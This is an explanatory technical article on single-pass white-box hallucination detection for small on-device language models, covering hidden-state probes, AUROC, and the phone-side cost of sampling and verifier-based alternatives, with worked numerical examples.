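# Single-pass white-box hallucination detection for on-device language models

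## What is single-pass white-box hallucination detection?

Single-pass white-box hallucination detection is a family of methods that use the numbers a language model computes while writing an answer to estimate whether that answer is wrong. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that the text supplied to the model does not support. "White-box" means that the detector reads the model's internals. "Single-pass" means that it uses only the computation that produced the answer, without generating more answers for comparison or using a second model as a judge. These methods output a risk score that indicates likely errors, but they do not look up facts to check the answer.

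Suppose a phone with no network connection runs an assistant with 3 billion parameters (the learned numbers, or weights, that make up a model). Its owner asks when Joe Biden became US president, and the model writes that he took office in 2020. Biden won the election in 2020 but took office in January 2021. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hallucination research, gives this sentence as its example of a simple factual error. Nothing in the wording shows that the sentence is wrong, and the application has perhaps a second to decide whether to show it, attach a warning or withhold it.

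Small models make this kind of mistake often. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis asked models that fit on phones 6,000 factual questions, and its *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) reports that the best model answered 15% correctly. A low score would do little harm if the models declined to answer the rest, but Nanbeige4.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, gave a wrong answer to 67% of the questions it didn't get right. LFM2.5-2.6B did so for 21%. The questions test precise, often specialist knowledge, so the models presumably do better on everyday questions.

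### One token through the model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the assistant has written "Biden took office in" and the year comes next. The latest token, "in", enters the network as an embedding, a list of numbers from a lookup table. The list has 2,048 numbers in Qwen2.5 3B, one of the models used in *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026).

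The vector then goes through a stack of layers, 35 of them in Google's small open model Gemma 4 E2B. In the standard design, called a transformer, each layer contains an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms the vector on its own. Both add their result to the vector instead of replacing it. Leaving out some rescaling, layer $l$ computes

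$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + \text{attention}^{(l)} + \text{feedforward}^{(l)}.$$

The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. A detector can read the hidden state of any token at any layer. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from hidden states whether the answer is wrong.

A detector can also read the model's attention weights. For every token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the matches into weights that sum to 1, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. The weights show where the model drew information from when it chose the year, such as the word "Biden" or a passage in a supplied document.

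After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into one number for each token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If "2020" had a logit of 5.0, "2021" had 4.5 and there were no other candidate tokens, the probabilities would be 62% and 38%. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. If it picks "2020", that is all the user sees, but a detector with access to the probabilities can also use the 38% for "2021". When building a detector, it matters that the hidden state used to predict "2020" belongs to the token "in", because "2020" gets hidden states of its own only on the next pass.

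The model processes the question's tokens faster than it generates the answer's. The question's tokens are all known in advance, so the model processes them together in a phase called prefill. It then generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. This phase is called decoding. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the software stores them in a KV cache and processes only the new token at each step. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of answers being generated at once.

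Google lists speeds of 557 tokens a second for prefill and 47 for decoding when Gemma 4 E2B runs on the processor of a Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra. At those speeds, a 60-token prompt takes about 0.1 seconds and a 20-token answer about 0.4, which leaves about half of our application's one-second limit. Generating four more answers of the same length, one after another, would take 1.7 seconds.

### What the detector is allowed to read

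Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, sort methods by the access they need. Access is easy to confuse with the number of answers a method needs. The two vary independently, as some of the methods in their benchmark show:

| Access | What the detector reads | Needs one answer | Needs several answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Output text only | Confidence that the model states in words | SelfCheckGPT: whether other samples support or contradict the answer |
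| Gray-box | Token probabilities | Perplexity: how improbable the answer's tokens were on average | Semantic entropy: how widely the samples spread over different meanings |
| White-box | Hidden states, attention and other internals | A probe on hidden states | EigenScore: how consistent the samples' hidden states are |

White-box methods can still require a lot of computation. EigenScore, for example, uses hidden states but also needs a batch of sampled answers. Perplexity is single-pass but not white-box. Software that can read hidden states can normally read token probabilities too, so a detector may combine them. In the OpenHalDet tests, greater access to the model raised the best achievable performance but did not reliably improve results across tasks and models.

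A model that runs on the user's own device is not automatically a white box. A developer who ships an open model inside an app can adapt the software to expose hidden states. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) notes that any script on a Mac with macOS 27 can call Apple's built-in model from the terminal, but that Apple's licence bars decompiling and reverse engineering. The script's author therefore has, in effect, only black-box access to Apple's model, even though its weights are on the same machine.

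### What counts as one pass

*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (Badu, 2026) defines "single pass" as one forward pass of the generator per decoding step, with no auxiliary generation passes for the same response. A forward pass is one trip through the layers from embedding to logits, so the model runs once per token, not once per response. The detector may do extra arithmetic on the vectors it collects. Badu's scoring network has fewer than 1.4 million parameters, compared with 8 billion in the largest model in the study.

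Several techniques that look similar fall outside this definition. One is to give the finished answer back to the same model and ask whether it is true. This requires a second pass because the model has to process a new prompt, even if its reply is a single word.

The observer model of Rathmayr and colleagues is harder to classify because they also describe their method as needing one forward pass. The observer runs this pass separately, after the response is complete. It reads the source document, the question and the response, generates nothing, and supplies hidden states to a linear probe. One probe can therefore check answers from any generator, including one available only through a closed interface. However, a phone would have to run this pass in addition to generating the answer, and would need memory for the observer if it is a different model from the assistant.

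Gradient-based detectors add a backward pass to compute gradients. A gradient measures how much some quantity, such as the probability of the answer, would change if a weight or a hidden state changed slightly. The software keeps intermediate results from the forward pass and works back through the layers, which typically takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The backward pass needs no second model and generates no extra text, but it is not part of producing the answer.

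### Before, during or after the answer

A single-pass detector can produce its score at three points. The earliest is the end of prefill, when the model has processed the question but not generated any of the answer. The detector can use the hidden state of the last prompt token at that point, and if the risk score is high, the application can decline or ask for clarification without spending time on decoding. Because there is no year to check yet, the score can only estimate how likely the model is to get the question wrong.

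The detector can update its score with each token during decoding. Badu illustrates this with the sentence "The capital of France is Zurich", where the risk score rises sharply near the last word. Across his tests, the score crossed its alarm threshold about 1.2 tokens after an error began. That is early enough to stop a long answer, but a one-sentence reply like the Biden example is almost finished by then, and a user watching the words appear has already read the wrong year. His detector also flagged some correct words. Of the tokens it flagged as part of a false name or entity, about 72% actually were.

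Once the model has generated the last token, the detector can average over the whole answer or read a single position. Semantic entropy probes, an earlier method that Rathmayr and colleagues review, can read either the last prompt token or the second-last token of the response. The very last token is hard to use because it is usually a marker that ends the answer. The software stops without feeding this marker back into the model, so the model never computes a hidden state for it.

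### False, or merely unsupported

The definition of hallucination at the start of this section covers both factual errors, such as the Biden answer, and answers that a supplied source doesn't support. Either fault can occur without the other. If the user had pasted in a biography and asked for an answer from that text, "2020" would be false but faithful to a biography that wrongly gave that year, while "January 2021" would be true but unsupported by a biography that gave no date. The survey by Li and colleagues cites a further division of unsupported outputs into intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which can't be verified against it.

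The meaning of a study's results depends on which kind of error it measures. Badu measures factual correctness. Rathmayr and colleagues count a response as hallucinated if human annotators marked any part of it as unsupported by the retrieved passages, whether or not it was true. A detector that does well by their standard can compare a response with a supplied text, but it may not be able to spot a wrong date from memory.

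### How to read an AUROC

Most studies report their results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right answer, counting ties as half.

Suppose a detector scores six answers. The three wrong ones get 0.81, 0.64 and 0.35, and the three right ones get 0.52, 0.30 and 0.12. Of the nine pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the detector scores the wrong answer higher in all but one (0.35 against 0.52). The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0.

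To act on individual answers, an application needs a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector above catches two of the three errors and flags one good answer. Halving every score would leave the AUROC at 0.89, but the same threshold would then catch no errors. In real measurements, the best single probe of Rathmayr and colleagues had a higher AUROC than a competing method that marks unsupported spans of text (0.894 against 0.864), but a lower F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5 (0.763 against 0.792). F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are bad with the share of bad responses that are flagged.

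Badu's main result is an AUROC of 0.755 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. This means that, given one hallucinated and one correct answer, the detector ranks them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. His stated split leaves only about 120 questions for testing, so the AUROC is a rough estimate.

### What "on-device" means at the end of 2026

Quantization stores a model's weights, and sometimes its activations (the intermediate values it computes), in fewer bits. Arm, the chip designer, describes this as trading a small amount of accuracy for a smaller and more efficient model. An unquantized model normally uses 16 bits per number, while int8 uses 8 and NF4, a format for weights, uses 4.

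Memory limits the size of the language models a phone can run. Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology* treats a model as phone-sized if it fits in 8 GB after quantization, including the KV cache for about 8,000 tokens, and tests such models at 4 bits or fewer. Models of up to about 9 billion parameters qualify, but on an iPhone 17 Pro, two models of that size needed 6.9 GB each and took more than 25 seconds to process a 1,024-token prompt and generate a 256-token reply. LFM2.5-2.6B needed 2.3 GB and took 8 seconds. The phone benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons (2026) covers a similar range, with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

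The models that phone makers build in are towards the lower end. Google derives the two versions of Gemini Nano 4, its current model for Android, from Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, according to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026). These have about 2.3 and 4.5 billion effective parameters, excluding large embedding tables. Few people have Gemini Nano 4 yet. In *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?*, Keverenge (2026) counted seven supported phones in August, whereas more than 140 million devices have some generation of Gemini Nano (Android Developers Blog, 2026).

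Apple offers two on-device models. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters. Apple does not state its bit width, but the technical report on the 2025 generation, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), describes training a model of that size for 2-bit weights. AFM 3 Core Advanced stores 20 billion parameters in flash and loads a selection for each prompt, so only 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. A probe for that model would have to work even though the active parameters change between prompts and sometimes mid-answer.

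Extreme quantization may let phones run larger models. In *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026), PrismML claims that its product, a 27-billion-parameter model cut to about 1 bit per weight, or 3.9 GB, fits on an iPhone 17 Pro. A 4-bit build takes 18 GB, which is too large for the phone and for most laptops. On-device models still usually have 1 to 4 billion active parameters at 4 bits or fewer, but much of the research on detectors uses larger models. Badu tested models of 7 and 8 billion parameters at 16 bits on data-centre processors. At that precision, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model alone take 16 GB, twice what Artificial Analysis allows for a phone.

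## What do extra samples and verifier models cost on a phone or laptop?

Single-pass detection appeals to developers of on-device software mainly because the alternatives seem to need too much computing power. *Empirical Analysis of Internal Hallucination Detection in Quantized LLMs* (2026) argues at the outset that repeated decoding may be too demanding for edge devices (phones, laptops and other local hardware). Its tests ran on a workstation with 128 GB of memory and did not time the alternatives. Rathmayr and colleagues estimate that sampling takes five to ten times the computing resources needed to generate one answer. That is about right for the amount of text generated, but the wait on a phone can be much shorter or longer than this suggests, depending on how the software schedules the samples and which model compares them.

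### How sampling-based detectors work

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers to one question spread over different meanings. First, the software asks the model the same question several times, picking tokens at random according to their probabilities so that the answers can differ. Then an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one statement follows from another, sorts the answers into clusters. Two answers share a cluster if each entails the other. Finally, the detector adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster $c$ and computes the entropy over clusters:

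$$SE = -\sum_c p(c)\,\log p(c).$$

Suppose the assistant answers the Biden question five times, and three answers say 2021 in different words while two say 2020. When token probabilities are unavailable, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler variant that takes each cluster's share of the samples as its probability. The entropy is then $-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx 0.67$. It would be 0 if all five answers had the same meaning, and $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ if all five had different meanings.

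Clustering can go wrong when answers differ in detail. "January 2021" entails "2021", but "2021" does not entail "January 2021", so a test that requires entailment in both directions separates them. Farquhar and colleagues describe a false alarm of this kind, where some samples gave the full launch date of a television service and others only the year. Their method, semantic entropy, targets what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. More seriously, it misses mistakes that the model makes every time. If all five samples say 2020, the entropy is 0 and the error goes undetected. Even so, across 30 combinations of task and model, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy that ignores shared meanings.

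Five samples form 10 pairs, and testing each pair in both directions takes 20 entailment checks. Ten samples, the number Farquhar and colleagues used, form 45 pairs and need up to 90 checks. The detector can instead compare each new answer with one member of each existing cluster, so five answers that all agree need only 8 checks. Wrong answers usually need more checks because their samples form more clusters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, *Semantic Uncertainty* found an average of 3.9 distinct meanings among the samples when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the entailment checks with distances between embeddings of the answers, but it still needs all the samples.

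Long answers take more work to check because they contain many claims. Farquhar and colleagues tested 21 biographies containing 150 claims, or about seven each. A language model split each biography into claims and wrote questions that those claims would answer. The model that wrote the biography then answered each question three more times. Even with one question per claim, that makes about 21 extra answers per biography, plus the calls that split the text and write the questions.

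*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) instead compares the answer the user sees with the samples. In the version that uses an entailment model, the score of sentence $r_i$ is the average probability that a sample $S^n$ contradicts it:

$$S(r_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{contradict} \mid r_i, S^n).$$

If three of five samples contradict "Biden took office in 2020" with probability 0.9 and the other two with probability 0.1, the sentence scores the average, 0.58. Each check runs in only one direction, so a one-sentence answer with five samples needs five checks. The original experiments used 20 samples and passages that averaged 8 sentences and 185 tokens, so each passage required about 160 checks and 3,700 extra tokens.

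Another version of SelfCheckGPT prompts a language model to judge whether each sample supports the sentence. It performed slightly better than the entailment version but needed more computation. Weaker models of the time, including LLaMA, failed at this kind of checking. Small models have improved since 2023, but a developer would have to test whether one small enough for a phone can check a sentence against its own samples.

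In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) cut the number of samples to five when testing two 3-billion-parameter models at 4 bits. They list the on-device computation for sampling $M$ answers as $M$ forward passes and $M$ entailment comparisons. This estimate is too low because, at one pass per token, five 45-token answers take 225 passes, and semantic entropy may have to compare 10 pairs of answers.

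### Why generating one answer is limited by memory

To generate a token, the processor uses nearly every weight in the model. The weights don't fit in the small memory on the processor itself, so it has to read them from main memory again for each token. If the weights occupy $W$ bytes and the memory delivers $B$ bytes a second, the time per token is at least

$$t_{\text{token}} \geq \frac{W}{B}.$$

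The arithmetic also takes time, because each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with $P$ weights therefore needs about $2P$ operations per token, which take at least $2P/F$ seconds on a processor that performs $F$ operations a second. The processor can calculate with one block of weights while the next is loading, so the time per token depends on whichever is slower, the loading or the arithmetic.

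*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (Hao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured both rates on a Qualcomm phone chip. The chip's neural processing unit (NPU), the part designed for neural networks, read from memory at just over 60 GB/s, and its matrix unit reached about 12 trillion operations a second. A model with 3.2 billion 4-bit weights occupies 1.6 GB, so reading it at 60 GB/s takes at least 27 milliseconds per token. The arithmetic would take about 0.5 milliseconds, so the matrix unit is idle roughly 98% of the time.

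At that speed, a 45-token answer takes 1.2 seconds, and generating five more samples one after another takes another 6.0 seconds. The SelfCheckGPT experiments used 20 samples per passage, which would take more than a minute and a half for a passage of average length.

Newer phones have faster memory. Jon Peddie Research's *qualcomm snapdragon 8 elite gen 5* lists support for LPDDR5X-9600 memory, which delivers 76.8 GB/s over a 64-bit connection. If the phone uses a connection of that width, five samples would take 4.7 seconds. Apple (2026) claims that the A20 Pro chip in the iPhone 18 Pro has 50% more memory bandwidth than its predecessor, but gives no figure in GB/s. The increase is consistent with a leak reported in MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Chip Leak Indicates Major GPU and Memory Bandwidth Improvements* (2026), which describes a change from a 64-bit connection to a 96-bit one. With memory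 as fast as the Snapdragon's, a 96-bit connection would deliver 115 GB/s, and five samples would take 3.1 seconds.

Real software takes longer than these lower bounds. *LazyWeights* (2026) reports using 40–64% of the available bandwidth on the Orin Nano Super, a small computer board. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) reports about 63% of the speed that bandwidth would allow on a desktop graphics card. At 40–64% efficiency, the six seconds in our example become 9 to 15. Formats described as 4-bit also often use more than 4 bits per weight. The one Hao and colleagues used averages 4.5 bits for most of the model and 8.5 for some of its matrices.

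The bandwidth rule has exceptions. On the Nano, another board that *LazyWeights* covers, arithmetic limited the speed and shrinking the weights saved little time. If a model is too large for memory, the device also has to fetch weights from storage for each token, which can take longer than everything else.

### Decoding the samples in parallel

The six-second estimate assumes that each sample waits for the previous one to finish, but it doesn't have to. The software can read a block of weights once, apply it to the current token of all five samples, and then move on to the next block. The samples can also share the KV cache of the prompt. If $K_{\text{prompt}}$ is the size of that cache and $K_{\text{answer}}$ the size of each sample's own, one step for $n$ samples takes at least

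$$t_{\text{step}} \geq \max\left(\frac{W + K_{\text{prompt}} + nK_{\text{answer}}}{B},\ \frac{2nP}{F}\right).$$

With a short prompt, the caches are small, and generating five samples together takes about 27 milliseconds per step, the same as generating one. All five would be ready in 1.2 seconds, instead of 6.0 seconds if generated one after another. If the software generated them alongside the visible answer, they would add almost no delay. By the same formula, arithmetic would become the bottleneck only at about 50 samples.

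The matrix unit that Hao and colleagues studied is well suited to generating several samples at once. It multiplies blocks of 32 by 32 numbers, and generating a single answer fills only one of the 32 rows with useful data. Hao and colleagues filled the other rows with parallel attempts at maths problems, and a separate scoring model picked the best. Sampling for hallucination detection would use the hardware in the same way. On all three phones they tested, total output per second rose substantially with the number of samples, although less than proportionally. At 16 samples, about half the computation time went to converting hidden states into logits, which their software did on the phone's ordinary processor.

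Generating five samples need not take five times as long as generating one if the software decodes them in parallel. *Accelerating Mobile Language Model via Speculative Decoding and NPU-Coordinated Execution* (2025) describes mobile NPUs as taking about the same time per step whether they process one token or several. In *SimpleTool* (2026), decoding eight sequences together increased the time per token by an average of 8.2% across models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

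Larger batches eventually take longer to finish. In *Understanding the Performance and Power of LLM Inferencing on Edge Accelerators* (2025), going from 32 to 128 sequences tripled a Llama model's output per second but raised the wait for the last token from 10 to 22 seconds. A hallucination detector needs far fewer samples, but it can't compute a score until the longest one is finished.

Energy use also rises with the number of samples, but less than proportionally. On a OnePlus 12, Hao and colleagues found that decoding eight samples with a 1.5-billion-parameter model used less energy than decoding one with a 3-billion-parameter model. If energy is roughly proportional to model size, eight samples from the smaller model use at most about twice as much energy as one. The phone's total power stayed below 5 watts.

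### How much memory the samples need

Each token adds a key and a value to the KV cache in every layer. The number of bytes it adds is

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head size} \times \text{bytes per number}.$$

The keys and values for five 45-token samples from Qwen2.5 1.5B take up 6.5 MB of memory, which is negligible next to about 750 MB of 4-bit weights. The model has 28 layers, each with 12 heads, which are attention calculations that run side by side. The heads in a layer share two sets of keys and values, called key-value heads, and each key or value contains 128 numbers. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, one token takes $2 \times 28 \times 2 \times 128 \times 2 = 28{,}672$ bytes, or about 29 kB.

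A long prompt can take up much more memory than the samples themselves. If the user pastes in an 8,000-token document, its cache takes 229 MB. Samples that share this cache add only their own 6.5 MB, but if the software copies it for each of five samples, the copies take 1.15 GB, more than the model itself. The processor would also have to read every copy at each step, roughly doubling the memory traffic of a single answer. *RooflineBench* (2026) identifies cache traffic as one reason why decoding on phones leaves processors underused. To get the full benefit of parallel samples, the software has to store the prompt's cache once and also read it only once per step for all the samples.

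### Whether phone software supports parallel samples

Parallel decoding on a phone is possible today, but it isn't yet a standard feature. Hao and colleagues added their NPU code to llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running language models. They had to reverse-engineer the instructions for the matrix unit because Qualcomm doesn't publish them. They rejected the other NPU systems they considered because these didn't use the NPU for decoding, lost too much accuracy or weren't open source. On the oldest of the three phones, the NPU couldn't address enough memory to run models of 3 billion parameters or more.

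The llama.cpp code for the phone's graphics processor (GPU) can also decode several sequences at once. It was faster than the NPU for a single answer but gained less from larger batches. A developer who ships a model with the app can choose between the GPU and NPU programs, but one who calls the phone's built-in model can batch requests only if its interface supports it.

*How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, found that the NPU's efficiency at attention depended on the model's design and the length of the context. It suggests running some attention calculations on the ordinary processor instead.

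### The memory and time a checker needs

Answers sampled in parallel still have to be compared. *Semantic Uncertainty* describes the added computation as small, but its main model had up to 30 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for the entailment model. On a phone, the entailment model would have about half as many parameters as the assistant, but at 16 bits per weight it would need 3 GB, nearly twice as much memory as our 4-bit assistant. Twenty checks of 60 tokens each would take about 3.6 trillion operations, or 0.3 seconds at the peak speed of the Qualcomm matrix unit, and longer in practice.

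A verifier model that judges the answer directly needs no extra samples. Rathmayr and colleagues tested three verifiers with 150, 396 and 770 million parameters, which take about 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter. The two smaller ones took 53 and 81 milliseconds per response on an A100, a data-centre processor.

Phones take much longer to process a document. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports that an iPhone 16 Pro running Qwen2.5 1.5B processed prompts at an average of about 600 tokens a second. At that rate, a verifier of the same size would take about 1.6 seconds to process a 1,000-token passage. A smaller verifier should take less time, roughly in proportion to its size.

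On an iPhone 16 Pro, the verifier also has to share 8 GB of memory with the assistant, the operating system and other apps. If the verifier can't stay in memory, the phone has to load it from storage for each check. Loading 1.5 GB at 2 GB/s, for example, would add 0.75 seconds. The delay can be much longer on slow hardware. On a Raspberry Pi with an add-on NPU, Tummalapalli and colleagues recorded 11.9 seconds before the first token when the model had to load, and 1.3 seconds once it was in memory.

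The assistant could judge its own answer instead. This needs no second set of weights, and if the question and answer are still in the KV cache, the model only has to process a short follow-up question and generate "yes" or "no". But models performed poorly when Rathmayr and colleagues asked them whether any part of a response was unsupported by its source. Qwen2.5 3B had an AUROC of 0.661, compared with 0.879 for a linear probe on its hidden states, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.418, worse than guessing. The responses were written by other models, and the study used only one prompt template, so a better prompt might narrow the gap.

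### Speed, energy and heat on real devices

Tummalapalli and colleagues also tested repeated text generation. They ran Qwen2.5 1.5B at 4 bits on two phones and a laptop, asking for the same long essay 20 times with a one-second pause between runs. The last two time columns below use their speeds to estimate how long it would take to generate five extra 45-token samples one after another, or 225 tokens in total.

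| Device | Fastest run | Sustained speed | 225 tokens at fastest speed | 225 tokens at sustained speed | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 40.5 tokens/s | 23.7 tokens/s | 5.6 s | 9.5 s | Not measured |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra | 12.2 tokens/s | 10.4 tokens/s | 18 s | 22 s | 0.15 J |
| Laptop with RTX 4050, on battery | 138.9 tokens/s | 131.7 tokens/s | 1.6 s | 1.7 s | 0.30 J |

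The iPhone was slower by the third essay, after generating about 1,600 tokens. An assistant that adds five samples to each 45-token answer would reach that total after six questions in quick succession, compared with 36 without the samples. Most people pause between questions, which lets the phone cool. Heat is a bigger problem for an assistant that runs a long list of tasks in the background. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) adds that when a hot phone slows down, the longer running time can increase the total energy used.

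The S24 Ultra's results depend heavily on its software. With its screen off and settings chosen to limit heat, the phone took about 91 seconds to process a 258-token prompt. The phone and laptop energy figures aren't directly comparable, because the laptop figure covers only the graphics processor and the phone figure comes from the battery gauge.

On the iPhone, generating 20 essays used 5% of the battery. At that rate, five extra samples would use about 0.07%, and checking 100 answers a day with five samples each would use about 7%. These estimates are rough because the battery reading is coarse, but energy probably matters little for occasional checks and more for an assistant that checks every answer. Decoding the samples in parallel should use less energy.

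Newer phones should handle heat better. Apple claims that the iPhone 18 Pro has twice the sustained performance of the iPhone 16 Pro, according to TechSpot's *Apple says new A20 Pro chip can sustain twice the performance*. If that held for language models, the 9.5 seconds in the table would fall to about 4.8. But our 3.2-billion-parameter assistant has about twice as many weights as the model in these tests, so it would run at roughly half the speed.

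### Sending the answer to a server

A server can check an answer quickly because it can run larger models on faster processors. The slowest detector that Rathmayr and colleagues timed on an A100, a probe on a 14-billion-parameter observer, took about 0.2 seconds per response. If sending the text and receiving the result took another 0.2 seconds, the user would wait less than half a second. The server needs only the text, so it can also check answers from a built-in model whose hidden states are inaccessible.

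Checking answers on a server doesn't help the phone in the Biden example, which has no connection, and it sends private text off the device. Apple promotes Apple Intelligence in its *iPhone 18 Pro Technical Specifications* by promising that no one else can access the user's data, "not even Apple". An app that uploaded every answer for checking would need to protect the data just as well, or tell users that it doesn't. It could upload less by computing a score on the device that takes little compute, and sending only the answers that the score flags as risky. If the connection is good and the text isn't sensitive, the app could have a larger model on the server answer the question instead.

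## How does a probe read a likely error from one hidden state?

Sampling more answers or running a verifier adds computation on the phone for every answer. A linear probe adds little, because it reuses a hidden state the model has already computed and needs only one multiplication and one addition for each number in it. Most of the effort comes earlier, when a developer collects the model's right and wrong answers and fits a formula that separates their hidden states.

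### From labelled answers to a risk score

In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) used a linear probe as a baseline, and their procedure is typical. They asked Qwen3 models 10,000 training questions from TriviaQA and labelled an answer correct if it contained the reference answer. For each answer, they saved the hidden state of the last token before the end marker and fitted a logistic regression to predict the label from it. They picked the layer that worked best on 1,000 validation questions and tested the probe on 17,944 others. The AUROC was between 0.755 and 0.766 for models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters.

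Logistic regression gives each number in the hidden state $h$ a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and a constant $b$, and converts the total into a risk between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose hidden states had three numbers instead of thousands, and training produced the weights $w = (0.5, 0, 4)$ and the constant $b = -2.5$. The assistant writes that Biden took office in 2020, and the state at the last token is $h = (0.5, 3, 1)$. The total is

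$$z = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 3 + 4 \times 1 - 2.5 = 1.75,$$

and the risk is $1/(1+e^{-1.75}) \approx 0.85$. The second number is the largest in the state but has no effect on the result. It might reflect the topic of the question, for example, which in this case has nothing to do with errors.

Training looks for the weights that minimise the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all the labelled answers. With $y = 1$ for a wrong answer and $y = 0$ for a right one, the loss for one answer is

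$$-\,y \ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p).$$

The Biden answer is wrong, so its loss is $-\ln 0.85 \approx 0.16$. If the answer had been right, the same score would have given a loss of 1.91. Developers usually add a penalty for large weights, because a formula with thousands of weights can otherwise fit chance patterns in the training set.

Studies differ in which tokens' hidden states the probe reads. In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues averaged the states of all the answer's tokens. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States*, compared several choices on 5,000 texts from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The choice made little difference at the last layer, where a small neural network classified 71.2% of the texts correctly from the last token, 69.9% from the average over tokens and 71.9% from the two combined.

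The developer also has to choose a threshold, using answers that were not used to fit the weights. In the AUROC example, with three wrong answers and three right ones, a threshold of 0.5 caught two errors and raised one false alarm. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would remove the false alarm and still catch both errors, while lowering it to 0.33 would catch all three errors with one false alarm.

Whether 0.6 or 0.33 is the better threshold depends on the rule used to choose it. Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026), in *MULTIHALUDET*, use Youden's J, the share of errors caught minus the share of right answers flagged, which is 0.67 at both thresholds. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, instead maximise F1, which is 0.80 at 0.6 and 0.86 at 0.33. The best thresholds for their five probes, all of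 which read many layers, ranged from 0.50 to 0.75 on validation data, so a developer can't assume that 0.5 is a good default.

### Class means, distances and small networks

A developer can also get weights without fitting a regression, by averaging the hidden states of the wrong answers and of the right answers and subtracting one mean from the other. Suppose the wrong answers in the three-number example average $(2, 1, 1)$ and the right ones $(0, 1, 0)$. The difference is $(2, 0, 1)$ and the midpoint is $(1, 1, 0.5)$. The Biden state then scores

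$$(2, 0, 1) \cdot \big[(0.5, 3, 1) - (1, 1, 0.5)\big] = -0.5.$$

This detector classifies a state with a score below zero as a right answer, so it misses the error. The first number gets the largest weight because its average differs most between the groups, but it could also vary widely within each group, which would make it a poor predictor.

Mahalanobis distance takes this variation into account. It measures how far a state lies from a group's mean $\mu_c$ relative to the usual spread in each direction:

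$$D_c^2(h) = (h-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c).$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose the three numbers vary independently, with variances of 4, 1 and 0.25 in both groups. The formula then divides each squared difference by the variance of that number. The squared distance is $2.25/4 + 4/1 + 0/0.25 \approx 4.56$ from the wrong answers and $0.25/4 + 4/1 + 1/0.25 \approx 8.06$ from the right ones. The Biden state is closer to the wrong answers, so this detector catches the error.

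Half the difference between the two squared distances is 1.75, the same total the logistic probe computed, because the example's weights equal $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{wrong}} - \mu_{\text{right}})$. When both groups have the same covariance, comparing the distances always reduces to a linear formula, so the device doesn't need to store the covariance matrix. If the groups also have bell-shaped distributions, these weights are ideal. Logistic regression learns its weights directly from the labels, without assuming a distribution shape.

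A detector could also measure only the distance from the right answers and flag distant states. It would need no examples of errors, but it might flag unusual questions that the model answers correctly. It would also have to store the matrix, which has 9.4 million entries for a state of 3,072 numbers. Estimating a matrix that can be inverted takes more than 3,072 labelled answers, unless the developer simplifies the matrix.

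All these methods except the one-sided distance draw a flat boundary between the groups, but a neural network can draw a curved one. The best-known example is SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations), which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), SAPLMA has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and an output between 0 and 1. Azaria and Mitchell tried it on five layers of two language models with about 7 billion parameters, training on five topics and testing on a sixth.

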